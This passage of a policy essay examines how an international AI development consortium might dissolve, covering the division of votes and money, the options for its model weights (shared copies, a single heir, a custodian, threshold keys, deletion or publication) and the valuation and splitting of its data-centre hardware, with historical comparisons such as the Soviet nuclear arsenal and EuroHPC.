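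Control over the closure could be divided much less equally than the payout. Bostrom gives an example in which all shares earn the same profit, but some have one vote and others have 1,000. If a company had 100 million one-vote shares and one million 1,000-vote shares, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have about 1% of the money and 91% of the votes. They could decide when to close the company and which buyer to accept, unless its charter gave the other shareholders a separate vote.

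Company law is also not designed to control who ends up with a dangerous model. A liquidator's main duty is to get a good price, which could mean selling the weights to the highest bidder. The government of the company's home country, which is the United States in Bostrom's main example, would probably intervene. Foreign shareholders might get their money, but the American government would decide who could have the technology.

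To protect other countries, Bostrom proposes placing some of the company's data centres abroad. If the United States broke its promises, the host governments might be able to seize them as a last resort, roughly as Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda did with shared assets in 1977. The threat could deter the United States from taking over the company, but seizing the data centres would leave each government with whatever was on its territory, and shareholders elsewhere with nothing from those sites.

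### Why closure gets so little attention

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a different kind of agreement might end, one in which states limit the computing power used to train AI. Finke compares treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that they mostly regulate withdrawal by individual states and that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty.

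Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits on AI training. The parties could extend the term by two years. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre is roughly four months. The survey does not deal with property. Four months may be enough notice for leaving such an agreement, but the League of Nations needed more than a year to wind up, even under good conditions.

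The omission is understandable, since an agreement to limit training would own little. However, Finke considers the creation of a global AI project as one condition for relaxing the limits. The agreement could then be replaced by an organization that owns a great deal.

Finke attributes the general neglect to early work naturally concentrating on the restrictions themselves. The same probably applies to proposals for joint development, whose advocates first have to persuade governments that the idea is possible. Discussing a break-up might also make a project less attractive to the states asked to pay for it.

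Another likely reason is that authors expect success to bring radical change. If a project developed AI far beyond human ability, its members might have more urgent concerns than the resale value of its chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that planning for the period after AGI should begin when a project does, if not long before. But she is writing about a project run by the American government alone, and the plans she wants concern military threats and relations with rival states. A consortium could also break up before it reached AGI, after a change of government or a dispute over money. This could happen when its models were already valuable and its members still had ordinary reasons to want them.

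### Settling it early or leaving it open

A treaty without terms for closure would be quicker to negotiate. Speed could matter a lot if governments believed a rival was close to a breakthrough. A dispute over an unlikely break-up could also delay work on safety. INTELSAT's founders started with interim terms and agreed on permanent ones later.

A rule chosen at the founding could also turn out badly, because nobody can know today whether a consortium's models would be its most valuable property or a hazard that no member should have. Giving every member a copy might seem fair at the founding but reckless ten years later. Forethought wants its project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible for this kind of reason.

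On the other hand, founders can be more impartial before they know who would gain from a rule. At the start, a government cannot tell whether it will want to leave or stay, or whether the consortium will close with a surplus or with large debts to accident victims, so it has some reason to accept a rule that would be fair in any of these cases. Ten years later, it would know its position and bargain for a rule that favors it.

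This argument is weaker for the United States under Forethought's plan. With a majority of the votes and half the computers on its territory, it would know from the start that it would probably do well in a break-up. The other founders have a better reason to settle the matter early, since their bargaining power would be greatest before they joined. Forethought notes that they could refuse to supply chips or the machines for making them. That threat would be much weaker once the project had its equipment and trained models.

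A short default rule would avoid most of the delay. CERN's founders specified a liquidator and a way to divide the money, but let the members agree on a different arrangement at dissolution. An AI treaty could do the same, but require a higher majority to change the rule so that the largest member could not rewrite it alone. Some risk of lock-in would remain, because a state that did well under the default could refuse to change it.

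Forethought's project most urgently needs a default rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline for definitive arrangements. The United States would keep its majority if the organization continued, and would still have half of the computers if the organization dissolved without a rule for the property. Either way, it would have little reason to compromise, so the other founders would need to agree with it on a different outcome before paying for their shares.

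## Who would receive the model weights

A default closure rule for an AI consortium would have to treat its model weights separately from its money. Whoever has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can share a trained model without losing the use of it, whereas the owner of a chip can keep others from using it. A consortium that closed could therefore give every member the whole model but could never be sure of getting a copy back.

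### Why the pro rata rule fails

Suppose states A, B and C paid 50%, 30% and 20% of a consortium's costs, and its best model would be worth $60 billion to a sole owner. If A alone takes the model, the pro rata rule works as it would for a headquarters, and A pays B $18 billion and C $12 billion. If all three take copies and compete for the same customers, each copy might be worth only $10 billion. The total value would then be halved, and A would receive the same as C despite having paid two and a half times as much.

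The others could compensate A by bringing it up to $15 billion, its half of the remaining $30 billion. B would pay it $1 billion and C $4 billion. This would restore the proportions but not the $30 billion lost when the model stopped being exclusive. The pro rata rule requires the members to value the weights before deciding who gets them, but the value depends on who gets them.

The rule also doesn't account for the danger to everyone else. If each holder had a 5% chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft per year would be 5% with one holder and 37% with nine, assuming the risks were independent.

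The members could choose among six outcomes, or different ones for different models.

| Outcome | Who gains most | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy for every member | Small contributors | Good security in every member state | One holder leaks the model |
| One heir | The heir, and the others if it pays them | Proof that nobody else kept a copy | The heir breaks its promises |
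| Successor or custodian | Members that do not trust each other | A trusted body with lasting funds | The host state takes control |
| Threshold key | Members too weak to become the heir | Holders that keep their shares safe | Too many shares are lost, or enough holders collude |
| Deletion | States that fear what others would do | Proof that no copy survives | Someone has hidden a copy |
| Publication | Outsiders with enough hardware | A model that is safe in anyone's hands | Misuse that nobody can reverse |

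### What the law protects

Copyright protects works that people create. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but a computer sets the individual weights, so it is doubtful whether copyright covers them, particularly in the United States, where the law requires a human author. The software around the model is much more likely to be protected.

Trade secret law fits model weights better. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights in a guarded data centre should qualify. But the protection ends once the weights become public, leaving the owner with little more than a claim against whoever leaked them.

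If nine former members had copies of the model weights, each would depend on the other eight to keep them secret. A dissolved organization also cannot sue over a leak, so the members would have to transfer the right to sue to a successor, or to themselves jointly, before the consortium dissolved.

Licence terms give limited protection in practice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's openly published models, although Meta's licence prohibits military use. A state that broke the licence terms for its copy of the weights would be even harder to sue than a company.

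A contracted AI company might keep a claim to the weights even under a treaty like Forethought's draft, which makes the project the owner. If the company had started from a model it already owned and trained it further, the final weights would contain the results of both periods of work, and nobody could separate them. The company might then ask for a licence fee, a copy or a veto over transfers. The project might also have granted the company commercial rights, which the members would have to honour or buy back at closure.

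The company's staff would also have had access to the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training a large model takes many teams, which gives many people access to its weights. The paper recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A development contract should therefore specify which copies the company must hand over or destroy when the consortium closes, and who may check that it has done so.

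### A copy for every member

Giving every member a copy is the easiest outcome to agree on, because the members don't have to value the weights or maintain a permanent institution. A government that suspects the others of keeping secret copies also loses nothing by making the copies official. Small contributors benefit most, if they can get enough hardware to run the model.

The arrangement is only as secure as its least secure holder. The research organization RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. According to Belfield, no AI company in September 2024 had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Stopping the most capable states requires more security, and Hastings-Woodhouse reports that RAND found this may be impossible without government help. Former members would have such help, but some governments are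 much better at providing it than others.

Each holder could also retrain its copy to remove safeguards or pass it to an ally. The consortium might make different tiny changes to each copy so investigators could trace a leak. This would deter careless holders more than determined ones, and it would not undo a leak.

Equal copies make the most sense for a model that is useful but not very dangerous, such as one built to predict the weather. For the most advanced general models, equal copies would turn one developer into several competitors, all starting from the same point.

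### One heir: the Soviet nuclear arsenal

If only one member receives the weights, there is only one copy to guard, but the other members need compensation and some reason to trust the recipient. States faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union, a state rather than an international organization, broke up in December 1991. Its strategic nuclear weapons were left in four countries, and only Russia ended up with them.

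| Country | Strategic weapons it inherited | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 104 large missiles, about 40 bombers | April 1995 |
| Ukraine | 176 missiles, 44 bombers | June 1996 |
| Belarus | 81 mobile missiles | November 1996 |

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, and about 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads. The weapons figures come from Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011), and the dates from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

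The new states first tried joint control of the Soviet nuclear weapons. An agreement signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991 put Russia in charge of the weapons but let Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine veto their use as long as the weapons stayed on their territory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. The joint command soon proved unworkable. Russia and Ukraine then agreed that missiles in Ukraine could be launched only on orders from both the Russian rocket forces and the Ukrainian president.

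In late 1993, however, American officials learned that Ukraine had physical control of the warheads in storage, which only its troops were guarding. Russia had removed the warheads' firing devices as a precaution. American officials thought Ukraine might become able to launch the missiles alone, though they considered Russia's warnings about this overstated.

Russia and Ukraine never agreed on who owned the warheads. Russia said they had always been its own, but it treated the missiles and bombers as Ukrainian, which spared it the cost of destroying them. Ukraine claimed a share of everything as a successor to the Soviet Union. When its parliament voted to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1994, it still described the country as an owner of nuclear weapons. Diplomats worked around this by adding a covering note stating that Ukraine was joining as a state without such weapons.

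That treaty was a major reason Russia became the only heir. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* explains that it recognized just five nuclear powers, so a sixth would have been an outcast. Keeping the arsenal would also have been expensive. Soon after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine told officials that the warheads would last no more than 10 to 15 years and that the facilities to maintain them would cost billions, possibly tens of billions, of dollars.

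Ukraine still wanted something in return. In January 1994 it reached a settlement with Russia and the United States, and the parties worked out the details over the following months.

| What Ukraine gave up | What it received |
|---|---|
| Strategic warheads | Reactor fuel for the uranium in them, less the cost of converting it |
| Tactical warheads, already in Russia since 1992 | Cancellation of $400–520 million of energy debt to Russia |
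| Missiles, silos and bombers | At least $175 million in American aid for dismantling them |
| A possible nuclear deterrent | Assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States about its borders and the use of force |

The exchange went in stages. In the first ten months, Russia was to send fuel containing 100 tons of uranium, and Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel shipments. Ukrainian experts could watch Russia dismantle the warheads, which mattered because Ukraine had halted its warhead shipments in March 1992, fearing that Russia was not destroying the ones it received. Russia promised the debt relief in a private letter because other former Soviet republics might have asked for the same.

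The assurances were much weaker than the payments. Ukraine wanted a binding security guarantee, but the United States refused to give one. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so American negotiators put on record that they meant "assurance". Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar assurances. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

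Fuel deliveries depended on Ukraine having more warheads to send, but the promises had to hold after it had none. An AI consortium's members should therefore get as much as possible from an heir before they give up their claims. Cash or other property would be safer than a promise of cheap access to the model for twenty years.

The weights would be harder to hand over than Ukraine's nuclear warheads were. Ukraine could count the warheads it sent to Russia by train, and it no longer had them once they arrived. A member that sent its weights to the successor could secretly keep a copy, so the successor might pay for exclusive possession and not get it. There is also no existing treaty that specifies which states may have the most advanced AI.

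The Soviet settlement also had a rich outsider to help pay for it: the United States, which had no claim to the weapons but badly wanted only one successor state to keep them. In Forethought's project, the United States would most likely receive the weights itself, and it is hard to think of another state that could put similar pressure on it.

### A successor or a custodian

The members could instead give the weights to another organization. This could be a successor that takes over the consortium's work and runs the models, or a custodian that keeps the weights under agreed conditions and is not free to use them. Both options suit members that do not trust one another. The founders could name the recipient before anyone knew which state would want the weights most.

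A successor organization would need a separate agreement giving it the weights. If it had the same members as the consortium, and they had dissolved the consortium because they could not agree on how to use a model, they would be unlikely to agree in the new organization, unless the dispute was really about money or management.

A custodian has a narrower task, much like the UN archives, which hold the weapons inspectors' sealed files. The custodian could let researchers test the model under supervision, or preserve it as evidence for people who said it had harmed them. Its rules would have to specify who could request access, who decided, and whether a single state could block a request. They should also forbid the custodian from using the old model to train a new one, since that would use the weights without releasing them.

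Security would be the main difficulty. A custodian with a few dozen employees could not defend the weights against a major intelligence service, so it would depend on the state where it kept them. That state might eventually take the weights without the other members' consent. Storing the encrypted weights in one country and the key in another would make them harder to take. The custodian would also need its own funding. Intelsat's supervisor became much weaker once it had to ask the company for its budget.

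### A threshold key held by former members

With a threshold key, the former members would keep the weights encrypted and split the decryption key into shares, so that a set number of holders had to act together to use it. They would not have to trust any single custodian. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for splitting a key in 1979. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of Forethought's plan on a discussion forum, suggests this method or a similar one.

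A small example shows how it works. Let the key be the number 7, and draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7:

y = 7 + 4x

Give three holders the points on the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 11, 15 and 19. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. A single holder cannot, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of six, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine:

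y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The five coefficients are random numbers that the holders do not know. Real systems use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. Five holders who combine their shares then learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have.

Forethought's proposal would require two-thirds of the consortium's nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, if this proves technically feasible. If each founder held one share of the decryption key, six would have to agree. The United States would hold 52% of the equity but only one key share, so any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it.

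Any four founders could make the weights unusable by refusing to help unlock them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought includes because they are essential to making chips, could do this together. The other five founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence and would need just one more partner to unlock the weights.

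The United States might not accept such a scheme. It could ask for a second lock that only it could open, similar to the double launch order for missiles in Ukraine. The other founders could not recover the weights without the United States, but the United States could keep the model locked forever on its own.

The number of shares needed to unlock a model would also matter more after the project closed. While the project existed, six founders who unlocked a model without a proper vote would be breaking its rules. Once it dissolved, the key would be the only restriction, unless the founders had signed a separate agreement that survived the closure. Six founders could then share the model among themselves and leave the other three with nothing. Raising the threshold to eight would prevent this, but it would also let any two founders block access.

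A high threshold also makes accidental loss more likely. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares to count the votes. One trustee lost his, and the association had to hold the election again, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). For the second election, it required only two of the three shares. The members of an AI consortium could not simply retrain a model that had cost billions of dollars.

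Suppose each of nine governments had a 10% chance of losing its share over several decades. If all nine shares were needed to recover the weights, the chance of losing the weights would be about 61%. If any six were enough, it would be less than 1%. These figures assume that the losses are independent, which they would not be in a war.

Splitting the key protects only stored weights. An ordinary computer needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. The split key would therefore not protect working copies already in use, or the stored weights once six holders had unlocked them. Before relying on the key, the members would have to shut down every working copy and be confident that nobody had kept one.

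Researchers have also looked for ways to share control of a running model. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) found that computing on encrypted numbers was far too slow for training large networks. It studied a faster method, in which each party holds a different part of the network. But parties with most of the network may be able to retrain the missing part, so the protection depends on how hard the retraining is.

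*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) spread a language model with eight billion weights over several servers without telling them which parts they held. It argues that the servers cannot reassemble the model as long as one of them is honest. The design is promising, but the other servers might try retraining to make up for the honest server's missing part.

A consortium's members might also share control of a model through protected areas inside chips, which the machine's owner should not be able to look into. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described this use as still hypothetical, so members who wanted to keep using a model after the break-up would need a host they trusted. If they only wanted to store it, a threshold key would work well.

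### Deletion

If the members could not agree on an owner, they could destroy the weights. This would most benefit states that expected not to receive them and everyone who feared the model. The members would lose a valuable asset, and creditors would lose a possible source of repayment, so the consortium would have to provide for its debts before deleting anything it could sell.

American regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A 2022 order made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data that its health app had illegally collected from children. In 2023 the FTC also ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models over its use of facial recognition.

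These orders were meant to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. A consortium could face the same complaint about its training data. While it existed, it would probably be immune from such an order, as the Tin Council was from most lawsuits, but a private company that later received the model would not be. Members should find out where the data came from before they accept a copy of the model, since a regulator might make the new owner delete it.

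The orders do not solve the problem of proving that every copy has been deleted. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, and a company that lies to a regulator risks heavy penalties. A government that secretly kept a military copy would have less to fear. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could miss a copy even if they searched every data centre the state owned.

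Good records would help if the consortium had kept them from the start. It could log every copy, keep the weights encrypted whenever they were not in use, and limit the number of machines that could decrypt them. Destroying the key would make all the encrypted copies useless at once, wherever they were. Any four of Forethought's founders could do this by destroying their shares of the key. That might be a safeguard against a hostile takeover, but it would also let a minority destroy property that belonged to everyone.

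Even if every copy of the weights were deleted, former members with the training data, the methods and enough computing power could build a similar model again. Deletion would still delay them, and a delay of a year or two might be very valuable if the model was one that its developers could not control.

People harmed by a model might also need it preserved as evidence, and researchers might want to study why it failed. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company existed. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that the models have interests that matter morally.

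That promise covers a model's retirement but not the end of the organization that holds its weights. If Anthropic joined a consortium under a similar policy, it would probably rather give the weights to a custodian than delete them. Sealed storage also leaves the option of deleting them later, but the longer they are stored, the greater the risk that someone steals them.

### Publication

Publishing the weights would end the argument over who should have them. Every member would get the model, no state would gain exclusive control, and nobody would have to pay a custodian. Researchers and companies in countries that never joined the consortium would also benefit. Publication could be a fair return for the public money spent on the project, although countries with a lot of computing power could use the model most.

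Publishing the weights is also the only outcome that the members could never change. Deletion is irreversible too if it works, but the members could train another model. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights and that users can bypass the safeguards, often by training the model a little further. Even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they do this. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish advanced models only after showing that the risks are manageable.

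A consortium might publish its model's weights while keeping some capabilities private. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) examines how developers can do this. Earlier researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the user entered a secret password. Others withheld some of the weights, but according to the paper, this is impractical for large models with many levels of access.

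If such a method were reliable, the public could receive a general assistant while a custodian kept the key to its knowledge of dangerous viruses. But if the developer had only locked that knowledge, it would still be in the published file. Anyone could spend years trying to unlock it, and the consortium would no longer exist to respond if someone succeeded. Leaving the dangerous material out of training would be safer, though someone could still add it afterwards.

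### How quickly a copy loses value

Some of these disputes would matter less over time. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that openly published models were 5 to 22 months behind the best private ones, depending on the task. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek updated a published model and brought it close to the leaders again within months, while Meta's new models disappointed. By December 2026 the best published models were still some months behind.

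Better training methods also make old models cheaper to reproduce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, and with no change in the price of computing, a model that cost $9 billion in computing to train would cost $1.5 billion a year later, $250 million after two years, and about $42 million after three. A rival would still need skilled staff and data, and progress could slow.

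The measured gaps come from a market with many competing companies, so a lead might last longer if only the consortium were allowed to train the most advanced models. But a ban based on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved. If they kept improving sixfold a year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations to train, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, would take only about 1.7 × 10²⁶ a year later. The draft lets the project change the limit, which the project would have to keep lowering to protect its lead.

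Delay would therefore make a settlement easier. A member that would fight for a copy of the newest model might agree to wait two years for it, and by then the heir would have earned most of what it could from exclusive use. In the example of the three states, A could pay B and C, keep the model to itself for two years, and then give them copies at little loss to itself. The founders could agree on the waiting period in advance without guessing what the model would be worth.

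Delay reduces a model's danger less than its commercial value. A model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but it keeps its capabilities. If it can help an amateur make a deadly virus, it will still be able to do so after better models have replaced it. Some threats fade as programmers fix the software flaws that the model could exploit. Others may grow, because more people will be able to run the model as the necessary hardware becomes cheaper.

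A fixed release date would therefore be a mistake for the most capable models. The members could instead allow release once independent testers found that equally dangerous models were already public, or that vaccines, security updates and other defences were good enough. In the first case, releasing one more model would add little risk. If neither condition was ever met, the weights would stay sealed, even if no company would pay anything for them.

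## Who would receive the computing hardware

Chips are easier to divide than the models that run on them. A consortium can count its chips and sell them, and a state that hands over a chip no longer has it. Chips also lose most of their value within about five years, so a long dispute would leave members little of value to divide.

Most of the difficulty comes from the hardware's location. Chips can be moved to another country, but the building, cooling system and grid connection have to stay. A state that received a million chips without a data centre ready for them would have to store them unused while they aged. The host country's government can also stop the chips from leaving.

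### What the host state promises

While an organization exists, its agreements with host states protect its property. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, a host's officials may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate what the UN owns, and UN premises are inviolable. The UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States also covers the supply of electricity, water and other public services. Such a provision would matter more for an AI consortium's data centre than for an office, because a host could shut down the data centre without entering it by cutting off its electricity.

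These protections belong to the organization, so they end when it dissolves or gives the property away. A private company that bought a data centre would have to obey local law like any other owner. A foreign government could claim state immunity, but this is usually weaker for commercial property, and a data centre that rents out computing time would probably count as commercial. The host could then tax the new owner, refuse to let it export the chips, or expropriate them and dispute compensation for years.

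The simplest precaution is to keep the organization in existence until every machine has a new owner, as the League of Nations did with its buildings. The host agreement can also set terms for the closure. If the UN moved its seat out of the United States, the parts of its 1947 host agreement needed for an orderly departure and the disposal of its property would stay in force. The United States could ask to buy the land and buildings at a fair value, which arbitrators would set if the two sides could not agree.

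A similar arrangement would suit an AI consortium's data centres, since the host would keep whatever can't be moved but could not set the price alone. The arbitrators would have to work much faster, because a year's delay, which matters little for an office tower, would reduce the value of a new set of chips by about a fifth.

### Equipment from UN field missions

The UN regularly has to remove property from countries where it no longer works, because its peacekeeping missions close. Its financial regulations set an order of priority for the equipment:

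1. Equipment in good condition goes to other peacekeeping missions or into a reserve for future ones.
2. Other UN activities that members fund through assessed contributions can have what peacekeepers do not need.
3. The UN can sell what is left to its agencies, other international organizations or non-governmental organizations.
4. It disposes of the rest commercially.

Under a separate rule, the host government receives any installation whose removal would set back the country's recovery, and it compensates the UN in a form the two agree on.

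The first steps work because the UN continues after a mission closes. A consortium that closed would have no other missions to receive its chips, but it could offer them first to a successor or to an international agency for testing AI systems. The rule on installations fits data centres well.

The UN needs the host government's cooperation to remove its equipment. When Mali's government made the UN mission leave in 2023, convoys waited for permission to collect equipment from bases in the north, and departing peacekeepers destroyed some of what they could not take. An AI consortium might likewise have to destroy chips that it could neither remove nor safely leave behind.

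### Europe's shared supercomputers

The closest existing model for shared AI hardware is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU, participating states and private members pay for supercomputers. An EU regulation created it, so it is not an international organization in the usual sense. Its members also accept a common court, which an AI consortium's members might not.

The original 2021 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, treats three kinds of machine differently. A 2026 amendment added AI gigafactories, which are data centres large enough to train and run very large AI models.

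| Machine | Owner | Most the EU pays | How EuroHPC's ownership ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | EuroHPC | 50% of purchase and running costs | Transfer to the host, sale or scrapping, after at least five years |
| Mid-range supercomputer | EuroHPC and public bodies from the host's side | 35% of purchase and running costs | EuroHPC's part goes to the host once its book value is zero |
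| Industrial supercomputer | EuroHPC, alone or with private partners | 35% of the purchase | Transfer to the partners, sale or scrapping, after at least four years |
| AI gigafactory | A private-led consortium, with EuroHPC owning the part the EU paid for | 17% of the computing equipment | As the hosting agreement provides, after at least five years |

For each machine, the EU receives a share of the computing time equal to its share of the costs. If a host takes over a supercomputer early, it must pay EuroHPC the residual value, meaning what remains of EuroHPC's investment after depreciation. Contract terms reproduced in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* reduce the value by the same amount each year for five years:

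residual value = EuroHPC's share of the cost × (1 − years in use ÷ 5)

For example, EuroHPC paid 34.2% of the €17.2 million for Vega, a supercomputer in Slovenia, according to IZUM's *Accepting day for Vega, the first new EuroHPC* (2021). On these terms, that share of about €5.9 million would have been worth €2.4 million after three years and nothing after five. Hosts of high-end and mid-range machines usually pay nothing, because the transfer normally comes after five years. This seems fair, since EuroHPC has had its share of the computing time by then.

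Before EuroHPC starts to buy a machine, it must sign an agreement with the host that covers how the machine's residual value is calculated, its transfer and its scrapping. This is the most useful rule for an AI consortium to copy. A host that still wants the machine, and may be competing with other countries for it, has much more reason to accept a price than a host that already has the machine running in its territory.

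The same regulation covers the closure of EuroHPC itself, which is due to end in 2033. It would close earlier if the EU or all the other members withdrew. Its board would appoint liquidators, who would use its assets to pay its debts. Each supercomputer would go to its host or private partners for its residual value, or the liquidators would sell or scrap it. Members at the time of closure would share any surplus in proportion to their financial contributions. Their liability for EuroHPC's debts is limited to those contributions.

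The word "financial" could cause a dispute. The regulation distinguishes financial contributions from contributions in kind, which include some of the hosts' running costs. On a literal reading, a host with large electricity bills would get no credit for them when the surplus was divided. Forethought's draft treaty also lets members contribute services or products instead of money, so a closure clause would have to state how to count land, power and chips.

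### Computing time instead of ownership

The amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, changes how the EU gets its money back. If a gigafactory's private owners take over EuroHPC's part, they give the EU computing time equal to the part's residual value instead of cash. If the part is scrapped, they pay all the costs, whereas EuroHPC and the host split those costs for a high-end supercomputer. Representatives of the European Commission and the states that provided public money must approve any plan to move critical equipment out of the EU.

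The EU can also buy guaranteed computing time from the start instead of owning anything. EuroHPC took this approach in July 2026, when it invited bids for up to seven gigafactories (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, and the EU had firmly committed about €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). One group of bids was due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the other group until 4 February 2027 so that governments can finish their budget procedures.

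If EuroHPC closes, public bodies that only buy computing time will have contracts but no chips to divide. Some of those contracts may run past 2033, and the regulation only requires a special procedure for contracts that outlast EuroHPC. Buying time avoids arguments over ownership but gives the buyer less protection. If the operator went bankrupt, an owner could ask for its machines back, while a customer might have to join the other creditors.

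### Dividing $100 billion of hardware

Suppose Forethought's project had spent $100 billion on hardware with a useful life of five years and closed after three. At EuroHPC's rate of depreciation, the hardware would be worth $40 billion on the books. Under the draft treaty, half of it would stand in the United States and half in the territory of one or more other founders. Each group's balance is:

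balance = (share of equity × total value) − value of the hardware it hosts

With no debts, and using the equity shares in the draft, the result in billions of dollars is:

| Group | Hosts | Is due | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 20.8 | +0.8 |
| Other founders | 20 | 6 | −14 |
| Countries in good standing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Later buyers | 0 | 9.2 | +9.2 |

The other founders would owe $14 billion, nearly all of it to investors that host none of the hardware. Dividing the value in proportion to contributions instead would give the United States another $2.3 billion.

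Paying the debt in cash or computing time would be more practical than paying in chips, because most of the recipients would have nowhere to run them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). After three years of depreciation, each would be worth about $12,500, so the hosts would have to ship about 1.1 million chips to settle the debt.

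### When book value is the wrong price

The hardware's market price depends on what else buyers can get, so it may differ from the book value, which is based on cost and age. Advanced chips can be very scarce because few companies make them. Belfield noted in 2024 that many steps in the chip supply chain had only one to three companies, while each type of internationally controlled nuclear equipment had between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A break-up could worsen a shortage, since several former members might start their own AI projects at once.

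| Market value of all the hardware | Other founders should pay | Error if they pay book value |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion, in a shortage | $24.5 billion | They pay $10.5 billion too little |
| $40 billion, equal to book value | $14 billion | None |
| $15 billion, after much better chips appear | $5.25 billion | They pay $8.75 billion too much |

The choice of price would make little financial difference to the United States, because its share of the hardware would almost equal its share of the equity. Even in the shortage, it would be owed only $1.4 billion. Mainly the other founders and the investors that host none of the hardware would argue over valuation.

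The members could avoid setting a price by dividing the computing time. At the sites outside the United States, the host founders would keep 30% of the time, the United States would get 4%, and the other investors would get 66%. These percentages hold whether the chips are worth $15 billion or $70 billion. Everyone would share the running costs in the same proportions. The EU's rule for gigafactories is similar, but someone still has to decide how many hours equal a given residual value.

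A share of computing time is useful only if the host keeps the machines running and lets outsiders use them privately. Investors that did not trust the host would prefer cash, and their greatest danger would be delay. The hardware in the example loses $20 billion of book value a year, so its book value would reach zero after two more years. By comparison, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda took seven years to agree on payment for the property that each had kept.

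The treaty should therefore fix the value as of the day of dissolution and require interest from then on. Better still, the hosts could leave a deposit outside their territory during the project. In the example, the other founders host 50% of the hardware and own 15%, so the deposit would be 35% of the book value, starting at $35 billion and falling to $14 billion after three years. Few governments would want to tie up that much money, but the project could build up a smaller deposit by holding back part of the hosts' profits.

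### Spreading the sites between countries

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, an American plan for atomic energy named after diplomat Dean Acheson and public official David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its most dangerous atomic plants. The report planned for the possibility that a host country would refuse to pay or cooperate at all. It assumed that no international guard force could hold a plant against the country around it.

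The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading an international atomic authority's plants among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". A state that seized the plants on its territory would gain little advantage, because other states would have similar plants on theirs. The report specifically mentions the possible collapse of the authority. The United States took a modified version of the plan to the UN, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and nobody has tested the idea.

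This protection is unusually strong because it does not depend on the host keeping a promise. Forethought's plan would only partly provide it. If the other eight founders hosted equal amounts, each would have 6.25% of the hardware, one-eighth of the United States' share. They could match the United States only by acting together, soon after the project had collapsed. Dividing the hardware equally among all nine founders would create a better balance, but the United States would probably refuse, and data centres that American companies owned outside the project could upset the balance anyway.

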